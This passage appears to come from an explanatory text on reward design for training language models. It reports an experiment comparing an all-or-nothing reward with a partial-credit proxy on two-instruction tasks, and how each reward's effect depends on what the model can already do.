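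The clearest test of whether a ceiling matters would be to train the same agent on V and on a version that levels off, such as arctan(V). Shang and colleagues ran a related test of the proxy's shape. They trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once, each a rule such as starting the answer with a verb. U was 1 if the answer followed both instructions and 0 otherwise. One group of models trained on U, and the other on a proxy that gave half a point for each instruction followed.

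Both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are highest for the same answers, so an agent that fully maximised either one would do equally well. Software can check U exactly, which is unusual for experiments with language models. When the model started out much better at one instruction than the other, the reward that gave half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

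The all-or-nothing reward wasn't always better. For some pairs of instructions, the model learned both with half points but failed with the all-or-nothing reward, even though it started out much better at one of them. The model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward until it happens to follow both instructions, so the better reward depends on what the model can already do.
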